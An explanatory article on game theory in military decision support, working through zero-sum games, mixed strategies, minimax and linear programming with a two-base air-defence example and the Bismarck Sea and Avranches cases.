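# Game Theory in Military Decision Support: Zero-Sum, Nash and Stackelberg Models in Defence Planning

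## What a game model adds to a military plan

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of more than one party. Armed forces use it in decision support, the analysis that helps commanders and officials compare options, such as where to site air defences, how to divide a force among several fronts and which weapons to buy. Three models are common. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium, defined by the mathematician John Nash around 1950, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is the best reply to the others. It also applies to conflicts that can leave both sides worse off. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side commits first and the other observes the commitment before responding.

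All three models include an opponent who makes choices. Unlike the weather, which is also outside a commander's control, an opponent may well act because of the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks make the second fatal 10% of the time, and cobras make the third fatal 20% of the time. With only these risks to consider, the traveller should take the safe bridge. But if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer waits on the far bank, the safe bridge becomes the obvious place for an ambush, and the pursuer can also work out any reason the fugitive finds for choosing another.

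### The two-base problem

In a small example, Blue, the side that receives the advice, keeps six aircraft at base A and three at base B. Blue has one air-defence battery, which can protect one base, and its opponent, Red, can strike one base. A strike destroys every aircraft at an unprotected base and none at a protected one.

Suppose first that the threat is a storm, and that Blue has one engineering unit, which can secure the aircraft at one base. Past storms of this kind have hit A 30% of the time and B 70%. If Blue secures A, its expected loss is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 aircraft. If it secures B, its expected loss is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so it should secure B. Blue's decision does not affect the storm's path.

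If the threat is Red again instead of the storm, and an intelligence officer estimates the same 30% and 70% from Red's past raids, the same arithmetic favours sending the battery to B. But if Red sees the battery at B, or guesses that it will go there, Red strikes A and Blue loses six aircraft. The 30% estimate no longer applies, because Blue's decision has changed Red's choice.

| Blue's payoff | Red strikes A | Red strikes B |
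|---|---|---|
| Blue protects A | 0 | −3 |
| Blue protects B | −6 | 0 |

Blue and Red are the players. Each row of the table is a strategy for Blue, and each column is a strategy for Red. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for Blue, with losses as negatives. A player's best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If Blue puts its battery at A, Red's best response is to strike B. If Red strikes B, Blue's best response is to protect B. Red then does best to strike A, and Blue's best response to that is to protect A again. So in every cell of the table, one of the players would do better by switching strategy.

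Payoffs can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal payoffs only rank outcomes, so any numbers in the same order will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces 3, 2 and 1 with 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 without changing the ordinal scale. Cardinal payoffs also measure how much better one outcome is than another. The expected losses above need cardinal payoffs because an average of ranks is meaningless. Using them also assumes that losing six aircraft is exactly twice as bad as losing three. If losing six would leave Blue unable to patrol its airspace at all, a more accurate payoff might be −20.

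The order of moves depends on what each side knows when it chooses, not on when it acts. If Blue sites its battery a week before the raid but Red never learns where, the game is simultaneous. The game becomes sequential if Red sees a satellite picture of the battery before choosing a target. A strategy is then a plan that covers everything the player might observe. Red now has four: strike A regardless, strike B regardless, strike whichever base lacks the battery, or strike whichever base has it. The third is clearly the best. Blue therefore loses three aircraft if it protects A and six if it protects B, so it should protect A, the opposite of the answer for the storm.

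Blue can reason this way only if it knows what Red can do and what Red wants. Under complete information, every player knows the players, their options and their payoffs. Most models also need these facts to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, include this stronger condition in their definition of complete information. The difference can change a plan. Suppose both sides know that base A holds six aircraft, but Blue wrongly believes that Red thinks the two bases are equal. Blue will then expect a different raid from the one Red is preparing.

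Game theorists also assume that the players are rational, in the narrow sense that they have consistent preferences and choose a best response to what the others do. Consistency means that a Red commander who prefers hitting A to hitting B, and hitting B to staying at home, must also prefer hitting A to staying at home. Rational players need not have moderate aims or shared values. Red may care more about the three aircraft at B than about the six at A because B stands on land that Red claims, and it may be willing to lose its whole strike force to hit them. An analyst who learns this should correct Red's payoffs and can still assume that Red is rational. But almost any steady pattern of behaviour fits some set of payoffs, so the analyst can predict very little from Red's rationality without specifying what Red wants.

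### Where a game enters staff planning

A military staff that follows its doctrine already produces most of a game table. It lists the distinct plans, or courses of action, open to its own side and to the opponent. It then predicts what would happen in each pairing, compares the results and recommends one course to the commander. In game theory, a course of action is a pure strategy, one the player chooses outright rather than by a random draw, and each predicted result goes in a cell of the table. O. G. Haywood drew this parallel in 1954, using two battles of the Second World War as examples.

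Joint Publication 5-0, the U.S. doctrine for joint planning, calls for staffs to test each course of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses. An article from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) notes that three friendly courses therefore require six tests, but that combatant commands, short of time and trained people, manage at best one per plan, on the commander's favourite course. A U.S. Army article on course-of-action analysis describes a similar weakness at lower levels: the Army's schools share no standard wargame, and staffs improvise their own systems and rules.

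A game model first adds a full table of outcomes, covering every pairing of the staff's options with the enemy's. Filling in only one cell can mislead badly. In the two-base problem, a staff that favours protecting B, and tests this only against the strike on B that it considers most likely, fills in one cell of six and records no losses. The next cell holds the −6, the outcome Red has every reason to seek. The model also adds a check on whether Red would still choose each course of action if it faced, or expected, a given plan. A staff that labels one enemy course "most likely" before settling on its own plan has skipped this check and assumed its result.

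Planners fill in the cells of the game table using experience, professional judgement, trials or other models, because the game model does not supply those numbers. If the estimates are bad, the plan will be bad however carefully the game is solved.

### Decision analysis, simulation and wargames

Planners have other methods for comparing options, which differ most clearly in how they determine Red's action. In one-sided decision analysis, the analyst gives each possible enemy action a probability and picks the plan with the best average result, as in the storm calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* rejects this approach for interactive situations, in which the others take one's own reasoning into account when they deliberate.

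Specialists in terrorism risk have argued about this at length, and Rios and Rios Insua describe both sides. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended standard risk methods, such as event trees, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or a failing pump. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may use the defender's own assessment. They imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which will probably fail. It carries out the third, so the ranking proves wrong because the attacker knew it. Another attacker, unsure of its own prospects, copies whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, so any ranking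 would have proved correct.

Secrecy does not remove the difficulty. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 on an easier target and 0.3 on a harder one. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker has only those odds to act on, it attacks the easier target. Heavy protection there saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for light protection of both. If the attacker can instead find out beforehand whether an attack on the easier target would work, and switches to the harder one if it would not, heavy protection of the easier target still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection of both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.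 The defender's best plan changes because the attacker can learn something before choosing, even though the defender's estimates of success stay the same.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar difference when dividing a limited budget among several sites. The best policy concentrates the money on priority sites when the threat is chance, but spreads it out when the threat is a strategic opponent. Ezell's position still has some merit where Red's action is fixed, for instance because Red has already issued orders that it cannot recall and had no way to foresee Blue's choice. A probability is then a fair summary of what Blue knows, although planners can seldom be sure that they are in that situation.

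In a combat simulation, a computer works out the course of an engagement from the forces, the weapons and a set of tactics written in beforehand. *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat*, a 1950s paper on evaluating future weapons, points out that any figure for a weapon's performance depends on tactics that either side could easily change. A new fighter that looks excellent against bombers flying straight and level may look poor once their crews have noticed how it attacks. Game theory offers a way to choose both sides' tactics before comparing the aircraft.

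The people playing Red in a wargame can bluff, misread a situation or think of a move that nobody had listed, which no solution of a fixed table can do. But each play follows only one path through the possible choices, and a different Red team might have taken another. A War on the Rocks proposal for a five-phase series of wargames in U.S. force planning uses the early games to establish what the future problem is before anyone chooses a technology to solve it. This is a sensible use of wargames, because they are good at finding options. Simulations can estimate what happens when two options meet, and planners can then use a game model to find which choices still work against an opponent who is making the same comparison.

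### Origins and scope

The mathematics that resolves the circular reasoning in the two-base problem dates from 1928, when John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game between two players has at least one pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which gave the subject its general form and supplied the method for constructing cardinal payoffs. Nearly all the early applications to international conflict used zero-sum games, which Zagare and Slantchev attribute partly to the book's emphasis and partly to the political climate of the early Cold War.

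Much of the early military work came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the U.S. Air Force. *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (McKinsey, 1952), a RAND textbook, lists military strategy among the subject's applications, alongside chess, bridge and poker. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) models a planning problem with a realistic structure. At each strike, both commanders divide their aircraft among attacking the enemy's air force, defending against such attacks, and supporting ground troops. Only ground support adds directly to the score, but a side that neglects the other two tasks will have fewer aircraft left for it. *Games of Strategy* (Dresher, 1961) brought the theory and its military uses to a wider readership, during a period of enthusiasm at RAND that later turned to disappointment.

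Research of this kind continues. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) builds on a classic game in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. It solves part of its model as a zero-sum game using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025), a study of Stackelberg games, came out of a research agreement between Australia's Department of Defence and the University of Adelaide.

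*Game Theory in Defence Applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reviews 29 papers and classifies each by domain (land, sea, air, cyber or space), military task and type of game. The tasks are allocating resources, manipulating information, controlling weapons and monitoring an adversary. The review classifies games by whether players can form coalitions, whether they move in sequence or simultaneously, whether their choices are discrete or continuous, whether the game is zero-sum, and how many players take part. Sequential games outnumber simultaneous ones by 19 to 10. Papers on naval warfare are rare, and the 29 papers seldom cite one another.

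By these codes, 25 of the papers use non-cooperative zero-sum games and the other four use cooperative games that are not zero-sum. None is coded as a non-cooperative game in which both sides can lose, the class for which Nash's idea matters most. This absence seems to reflect the coding more than the field. One of the 25, by Vicki Bier and colleagues, models attacks in which the attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss, so the game is zero-sum only if the two are equal. Another, on defence contracts, concerns cooperation and defection between a ministry and its suppliers, who presumably both gain from a project that works. Experts also selected the 29 papers without an exhaustive search, so the counts are better evidence of which kinds of model exist than of how common each kind is.

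### Four assumptions

The simplest version of the two-base problem rests on four assumptions. Models of real operations often relax one or two of them.

- The two sides have exactly opposed interests. Every aircraft that Blue loses is worth as much to Red as it was to Blue, and no outcome is bad for both.
- Both sides know the payoffs. Ho and colleagues found that putting numbers on outcomes gave modellers more trouble than listing the players or their options, and they warn that errors in those numbers can build up until they change the result of the game.
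- Both sides know the order of moves, including what each will have seen by the time it chooses. Blue's best answer in the two-base problem depends on whether Red has the satellite picture.
- Red optimises. It works out its best response and carries it out, without habit, haste or error.

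## Zero-sum games and the strategy that guarantees a result

The payoffs of −6 and −3 in the two-base problem were based only on aircraft. Suppose Blue's staff also counts the runways, fuel and repair shops, and values base A at 10 and base B at 6. A strike on a defended base still destroys nothing. The game is still zero-sum, so one payoff table serves both sides. Blue tries to maximise the payoff, and Red tries to minimise it.

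| Blue's payoff | Red strikes A | Red strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue covers A | 0 | −6 |
| Blue covers B | −10 | 0 |

*Lecture 14* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) includes a version of this standard teaching game with one aircraft, one anti-aircraft gun and three targets.

When outcomes depend on chance, opposite rankings are not enough to make a game zero-sum. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that two players can rank three outcomes in opposite orders and still both prefer the middle one to an even gamble between the other two, which gives them a shared interest in avoiding the gamble. The two-base model rules this out by assuming that both sides care only about the average loss.

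### Dominance, maximin and saddle points

The easiest step in solving a game is to discard bad options. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opposing choice and better against some. Suppose Blue could also hold its battery in reserve and cover neither base. Blue would then lose 10 if Red struck A and 6 if Red struck B. If Blue covered A instead, it would lose 0 if Red struck A and still lose 6 if Red struck B. Covering A therefore dominates the reserve option, which Blue can discard without worsening the result it can guarantee.

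Dominance also limits how far a commander should go to achieve surprise. The strategist Edward Luttwak argues that in war a bad road can be the better choice because the enemy may defend it less, but he accepts that pursuing surprise too far is self-defeating. Blanken (2012), in *Reconciling Strategic Studies…with Itself*, makes this limit precise using strict dominance. A plan is strictly dominated if another does better against every opposing choice. Such a plan would surprise the enemy, but a rational player never uses it, so it cannot serve as a threat.

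Neither of Blue's two remaining options dominates the other, so Blue has to compare their worst cases. It could lose 6 by covering A or 10 by covering B. If Blue must make a fixed choice, covering A is its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Red looks for a minimax strategy, which minimises Blue's best possible payoff. Either strike might meet the battery and gain nothing, so a fixed choice guarantees Red only 0. Fixed choices therefore leave the result unsettled between 0, which Red can guarantee, and 6, the most Blue can lose by covering A.

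Some games have no such gap. *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), a RAND primer for readers without mathematics, describes a couple choosing a campsite at a road junction. Ray, who likes high ground, picks the east-west road, and Dotty, who likes low ground, picks the north-south road. The table gives the altitudes in thousands of feet.

| | Dotty 1 | Dotty 2 | Dotty 3 | Dotty 4 | Lowest |
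|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ray 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ray 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ray 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Highest | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | |

Ray's third road guarantees at least 3,000 feet, and Dotty's second road guarantees at most 3,000. The cell where they meet is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing roads alone. Either could announce the choice in advance and lose nothing. But if the junction of Ray 4 and Dotty 2 stood at 6,000 feet instead of 2,000, there would be no saddle point, because the lowest maximum Dotty could guarantee would be 5,000 feet, while Ray could still guarantee only 3,000. Williams puts the chance of a saddle point in a four-by-four table of random numbers at about one in ten.

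### Mixed strategies

Without a saddle point, any fixed choice that Red can predict costs Blue more than it needs to lose. Blue can do better with a mixed strategy, in which it chooses at random with stated probabilities. Let p be the probability that Blue covers A. A strike on A then costs Blue 10 × (1 − p) on average, and a strike on B costs 6 × p. As p rises, the first figure falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

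10 × (1 − p) = 6 × p, which gives p = 10/16 = 0.625.

The average loss is then 3.75 whichever base Red strikes. Blue has cut its guaranteed loss from 6 to 3.75 without any new equipment.

Red can do the same calculation. If it strikes A with probability q, it gains 6 × (1 − q) on average when Blue covers A and 10 × q when Blue covers B. These are equal at q = 0.375, where Red averages 3.75 whatever Blue does. Williams gives a shortcut for any game with two options on each side, which is to subtract one column from the other and swap the two differences, ignoring their signs. Here this gives Blue odds of 10 to 6 for covering A, and doing the same with the rows gives Red odds of 6 to 10 for striking it. The shortcut usually gives wrong results in a game with a saddle point, so the analyst has to check for one first.

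Red strikes A, the more valuable base, only 37.5% of the time because Blue defends it more often than B. An attack on A gets through 37.5% of the time and gains 10, while an attack on B gets through 62.5% of the time and gains 6. Both average 3.75, so Red has no reason to prefer A. If Red struck A more often and Blue learned this, Blue would keep the battery there and Red's average gain would fall. If Red struck A 50% of the time, for example, its average gain would be 3. Red therefore sets its odds so that Blue gains nothing by favouring either base.

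*Solution for Problem Set 4* gives the formulas for any two target values, v₁ and v₂. The defender covers the first target with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂), the attacker strikes it with probability v₂/(v₁ + v₂), and the average loss is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Doubling A's value to 20 would raise Blue's coverage of A to about 77%, cut Red's attacks on it to about 23%, and increase the average loss from 3.75 to only about 4.6. Red would attack A less often because, at these probabilities, the extra protection deters more attacks than the extra value attracts.

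### The minimax theorem and the linear program

In the two-base problem, Blue's best guarantee exactly equals the most that Red can be sure of gaining. Von Neumann's 1928 result, the minimax theorem, establishes that this happens in every finite zero-sum game between two players. For each such game there is a number, the value of the game, such that Blue has a mixed strategy that averages at least this much whatever Red does, and Red has one that holds Blue to at most this much whatever Blue does. In symbols, where y is Blue's mixed strategy, x is Red's and E(y, x) is Blue's average payoff:

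max over y of min over x of E(y, x) = min over x of max over y of E(y, x).

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose Red has a mixture that guarantees an average gain of at least u, and Blue has one that limits its average loss to v. If they play these against each other, Red's average gain is at least u and at most v, so u cannot exceed v. An analyst can therefore check an answer by seeing whether the two guarantees match. Blue's probability of 0.625 limits its average loss to 3.75 and Red's probability of 0.375 secures an average gain of 3.75, so neither side can improve its guarantee, however the two probabilities were found.

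The other half is that the two guarantees are equal, and a graph shows why. Each of Blue's options is a point whose first coordinate is the payoff against a strike on A and whose second is the payoff against a strike on B. Covering A is (0, −6) and covering B is (−10, 0). By mixing the two, Blue can reach any point on the straight line between them, and the point with the best worst case is (−3.75, −3.75). No point on the line is better in both coordinates, because it would then have a better worst case, so the line never enters the region above and to the right of (−3.75, −3.75).

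A straight boundary can always separate two convex shapes (shapes without dents or holes) that do not overlap. Here the boundary is the line where 0.375 times the first coordinate plus 0.625 times the second equals −3.75. Those two weights are Red's mixed strategy. Every point Blue can reach lies on or below this line, so Blue cannot average more than −3.75 against that strategy. The same argument works for any finite number of options, though the graph may need more dimensions.

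In practice, analysts solve larger games with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let aᵢⱼ be Blue's payoff when Blue uses option i and Red uses option j, and let yᵢ be the probability that Blue gives to option i. If Blue has m options, its program is:

- maximise u
- subject to y₁a₁ⱼ + y₂a₂ⱼ + … + yₘaₘⱼ ≥ u for every Red option j
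- with y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = 1 and no yᵢ below zero.

The number u is the result Blue can guarantee, and there is one constraint for each of Red's pure strategies. As *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes, a Blue mixture that satisfies these constraints also guarantees u against Red's mixed strategies, because the result against a mixed strategy is an average of the results against pure ones. For the two bases, the program is to maximise u subject to −10y₂ ≥ u, −6y₁ ≥ u and y₁ + y₂ = 1, where y₁ is the probability of covering A. The solution is y₁ = 0.625, y₂ = 0.375 and u = −3.75.

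If Red has n options and gives option j the probability xⱼ, its program mirrors Blue's:

- minimise v
- subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ v for every Blue option i
- with x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1 and no xⱼ below zero.

Mathematicians call two programs related in this way duals. If both programs have solutions that meet their constraints, their best values are equal. Von Stengel (2022) derives the minimax theorem from this general result in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. He also shows that adding the same constant to every payoff changes the value of the game by that amount and leaves the best strategies unchanged. Blue's staff could therefore score an undamaged base as 0 or as 100, as long as the differences between outcomes stay the same.

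The link between games and linear programming goes back to October 1947, when George Dantzig described his early work on linear programs to von Neumann. Von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his own minimax theorem. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* treats the two results as equivalent, but von Stengel shows that Dantzig's 1951 proof of duality from the minimax theorem relies on an extra assumption strong enough to prove duality by itself. Later proofs have closed this gap. The gap never affected planners, because they use linear programs to solve games and don't need to use games to solve linear programs.

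A computer can solve these programs efficiently. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) notes, however, that even an approximate equilibrium is hard to compute in general for games that have three or more players or are not zero-sum. Some military games are too large to write out as a table and need other algorithms.

Adding a third target shows why the strategies should be calculated rather than guessed. Suppose Blue also has a fuel depot worth 3. Red gains at most 3 by striking it, even when it is undefended, but can average 3.75 by mixing strikes on A and B, so Red should ignore the depot and Blue can leave it uncovered. If the depot is worth 5, the formulas in *Solution for Problem Set 4* have Blue cover A about 57% of the time, B 29% and the depot 14%. Red strikes A 21% of the time, B 36% and the depot 43%, so the least valuable target receives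 the most attacks. Blue's average loss rises from 3.75 to about 4.3.

In *Problem Set 5 (Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium)*, Rubinstein (2004) places 5, 4 and 1 troops at the three targets. The attacker can average 20/9, or about 2.2, by attacking only the larger two, so it never attacks the lone soldier.

### What the guarantee buys

According to Williams, the aim of these calculations is to gain as much as one safely can against a skilful opponent with the opposite goal. He calls the theory conservative because it never relies on the enemy being ignorant or stupid. This caution means Blue may miss gains when Red makes a mistake.

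| How often Blue covers A | Loss if Red strikes A | Loss if Red strikes B | Loss if Red strikes A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 2 | 4.8 | 3.12 |
| Always | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

At 62.5%, Blue loses 3.75 on average however Red divides its strikes between the two bases. A Red commander who always strikes A out of habit does just as well as one who has solved the game. Blue loses less than 3.75 only if Red makes a different kind of error, such as striking the depot, which is worth 3.

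Suppose Blue knows that Red strikes A 60% of the time. Covering A every time cuts Blue's average loss to 2.4, which is 1.35 below the guarantee. But if Red notices and switches to B, Blue loses 6, which is 2.25 above the guarantee. Li and colleagues define a strategy's exploitability as this shortfall from the value of the game when the opponent makes its best response. As a compromise, Blue can cover A 80% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 0.63 below the guarantee if the estimate is right and has an exploitability of 1.05.

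How far Blue should exploit Red's mistake depends on how likely Red is to adapt. If Red will either keep to its 60% or switch entirely to B, always covering A has the lower average loss as long as the chance of a switch is below 37.5%. That chance may well be low enough in a single raid planned before Red could learn of Blue's new policy, but probably not in a long campaign against an enemy with good reconnaissance. Later models of error-prone opponents are designed to predict such mistakes so that Blue can exploit them with less risk.

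The guarantee limits only Blue's average loss, to 3.75 per raid. If both sides use their best mixtures, Blue loses nothing in about 47% of raids, 6 in about 39% and 10 in about 14%. If Blue always covers A, its average loss against a well-informed enemy is higher, but it never loses more than 6 in a raid. Williams warns that average payoffs suit only a player who can survive the bad outcomes, and that otherwise the payoffs need correcting. If losing A would end Blue's campaign and the loss should count as 30, Blue should cover A 83% of the time. The corrected game may no longer be zero-sum, because a loss that ruins Blue need not be worth as much to Red.

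Mistaken payoffs also weaken the guarantee. If A is really worth 12 and Blue defends it 62.5% of the time, Red can average 4.5 by striking it, whereas the right mixture would have held the loss to 4. Williams ran a small experiment with random errors in payoff tables and found that the greatest possible loss was under 0.30 in about half the cases, in games worth roughly 3 to 4.

### Randomising a decision taken once

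A probability of 62.5% is easy to interpret if Blue moves its battery every night, but harder to interpret if there will be only one raid. Williams replies that the mathematics was developed for a single play, and that long-run frequencies are only a convenient way to explain it. His main argument for randomising is that it conceals Blue's choice. If an enemy with excellent intelligence can work out or overhear any reason Blue has for its choice, the only safe method is a draw whose result Blue itself does not know in advance. Blue could toss a coin three times and assign five of the eight equally likely results to A. Red may know these odds, as long as it does not learn the result of the draw.

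If Red discovers where the battery is, it strikes the other base. Blue then loses 7.5 on average if it covers A with 62.5% probability, but only 6 if it always covers A. Suppose Red knows Blue's odds and also has some chance of learning the battery's location before it strikes. Blue should still cover A with 62.5% probability if that chance is below 60%, and should always cover A if it is higher.

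A commander who hopes to outguess the enemy but is unsure of succeeding can also randomise as a hedge against being predicted. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson model players who each hold a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. Almost every player in their model strictly prefers its choice, whereas in the basic game a player facing the equilibrium mixture is indifferent between its options. They conclude that a mixed strategy is partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty.

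On another reading, the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the opponent's beliefs. Blue puts its battery at A for ordinary reasons, without randomising, and the 62.5% is how sure Red is of finding it there. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this makes the theory a weak predictor, because it predicts only that each side will choose a best response to its beliefs. In the two-base problem, every combination of moves meets that condition. They also doubt a related account, in which a player's choice depends on some private factor that has no bearing on the game. If a manager's decisions depended on what he had for breakfast, for example, a rise in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

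These interpretations matter more for predicting Red's decision than for making Blue's. A mixture of 62.5% limits Blue's average loss to 3.75 whether Red is randomising, following a habit or guessing, provided Red does not see the result of the draw.

Many officers would still object that a commander cannot justify a coin toss. Suppose the draw sends the battery to B, Red strikes A, and Blue loses 10. Investigators will ask why the more valuable base had no cover, and replying that the choice was random will sound like an admission of negligence. Williams answers that the commander has already used judgement to list the options, value the outcomes and calculate the odds, so the chance device is "an instrument of your will and not your master". The commander could add that a fixed policy of covering A would have led Red to strike B. This is a good defence, but it may persuade few people after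 a disaster, so a commander who intends to randomise should get superiors to approve the odds beforehand.

Blanken doubts that tossing a coin is much use in itself, and argues that randomising helps only if it leaves the enemy uncertain. He cites the Allied deception before the Normandy landings, which led the Germans to fortify both Normandy and Calais and to hold back armoured reserves. He contrasts this with the German attack at Kursk, which the Soviet defenders expected and had prepared for. But the Allies had reasons for choosing Normandy and hid their choice well, so the case supports concealment more than randomising. Successful deception can also beat any mixture. If Red believes that the battery is at A when it is really at B, it strikes B and gains nothing. But if Red sees through the deception, Blue loses 10, whereas a fair draw does not depend on deceiving Red.

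The odds protect Blue only if the commander follows the draw, even when a report points the other way. If the draw sends the battery to B just as a report suggests that Red favours A, the commander may be tempted to move it back. Covering A is the better choice whenever the chance of a strike there is above 37.5%. But if Red can plant such reports, or can guess that Blue always overrules a draw in favour of B, then Blue will always cover A, and Red can strike B and gain 6.

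Calculating those odds also takes cardinal payoffs, and Blanken notes that military planners can usually do no more than rank their outcomes.

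## Choosing a course of action with a payoff matrix

Officers have nevertheless filled in payoff tables for real campaigns, often by simply ranking the outcomes. The idea goes back to Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), which grew out of his work as a student at the U.S. Air War College in 1950. Haywood compared von Neumann's theory with the doctrine American staffs already followed and found them closely analogous. Beebe's *Military Decision From the Viewpoint of Game Theory* (1957) presented the Navy's version of the argument.

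### Capabilities against intentions

American doctrine in Haywood's time required commanders to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities, meaning what the enemy could do rather than what it seemed likely to do. A staff that applies this strictly looks for the most damaging enemy reply to each of its own plans and prefers the plan that comes out best against such replies, which is very nearly the maximin rule. Haywood called the doctrine conservative, and he thought game theory could show how much risk a commander takes by acting on an estimate of the enemy's intentions instead.

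The doctrine does not match maximin exactly, because "greatest promise of success" could also describe a plan that does very well against five enemy courses and fails against the sixth. Maximin may well reject such a plan. Under the doctrine, the commander judges how much one bad outcome in the matrix matters.

Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a monograph from the U.S. Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, argues for planning against an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. Whatever the enemy intends must be among the things it can do, so a plan that can counter every capability can also counter the intended action. He repeats Haywood's example of Pearl Harbor, where American strategists did not account for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. In a classroom exercise he describes on the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, the officer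 commanding the Arab side planned around Israel's air force and mobilisation system, and reached every operational objective by the end of the first turn. A single play of the exercise can't show how a plan based on Israeli intentions would have done.

Cantwell admits that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover every enemy course of action and still mass against the enemy. Blue has this problem, with one battery for two bases. Planning against the enemy's capabilities then means choosing which loss to risk, so the staff needs a way to compare the losses.

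### The Bismarck Sea

In early 1943 Allied intelligence learned that Japan would send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had orders to destroy it. The convoy could pass north or south of New Britain, and either route took three days. Forecasters expected rain and poor visibility in the north and clear weather in the south. Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search. Koudela's *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, a Hungarian study of Haywood's work, reproduces Haywood's table of the days left for bombing.

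| Days of bombing | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Highest | 2 | 3 | |

If both sides choose the north, Kenney loses a day to the weather. If he searches north and the convoy sails south, his aircraft find it easily but lose a day moving south. If he searches south and the convoy sails north, he loses two days to the distance and the weather.

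Kenney's maximin choice is to search north, which guarantees him at least two days. The Japanese can hold him to two days by sailing north, so the top left cell is a saddle point. Dominance gives the same result. The northern route is as good for the convoy as the southern one if Kenney searches north, and better if he searches south, so the Japanese have no reason to sail south. Kenney can therefore expect two days if he searches north and one if he searches south, so he searches north.

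Both sides did choose the north. Station HYPO's *February 19 1943 U.S. Navy Cryptanalysts Provided Solid Intelligence to Gen. MacArthur* (2020) puts the Japanese losses at eight transports and four destroyers. Of the 6,912 51st Division troops aboard, about 3,900 survived, and only 1,000 of them reached Lae.

Koudela argues that the Japanese choice was still reasonable. A similar operation had succeeded two months earlier, and the Japanese did not know that the Americans had a new bombing technique. The technique made each day of bombing deadlier on both routes, so it gave the convoy no reason to prefer the southern one. It might have given the Japanese a reason to stay in Rabaul, but Haywood's table does not include that option.

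The table also shows the risk of acting on a belief about the enemy's intentions. Searching south because he believed the convoy would sail that way would have gained Kenney a day if he was right and lost him a day if he was wrong.

### Avranches

Haywood's second battle has no saddle point. In early August 1944, American forces were advancing out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches. General Omar Bradley could send troops back to reinforce the gap, send them east to harass a German withdrawal or cut it off, or hold them in place for a day. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge could attack the gap or withdraw. Koudela describes the outcomes in words because nobody could measure them on a common scale, though he considers their order fairly clear. The numbers below only rank the outcomes, from 6 for Bradley's best to 1 for his worst.

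| | Kluge attacks the gap | Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley reinforces the gap | Gap holds (2) | Weak pressure on the withdrawal (3) |
| Bradley sends troops east | Germans cut the gap (1) | Strong pressure on the withdrawal (5) |
| Bradley holds for a day | Gap holds, Germans encircled (6) | Moderate pressure on the withdrawal (4) |

Holding dominates reinforcing. It also has a better worst case than sending the troops east, so it is Bradley's maximin choice. Kluge's cautious choice is to withdraw, because the worst he then faces is strong pressure, whereas an attack could end in encirclement. But if Bradley expects a withdrawal, he does better to send the troops east, and if Kluge expects Bradley to do that, Kluge does better to attack. The reasoning goes round in a circle, as it did with the two bases.

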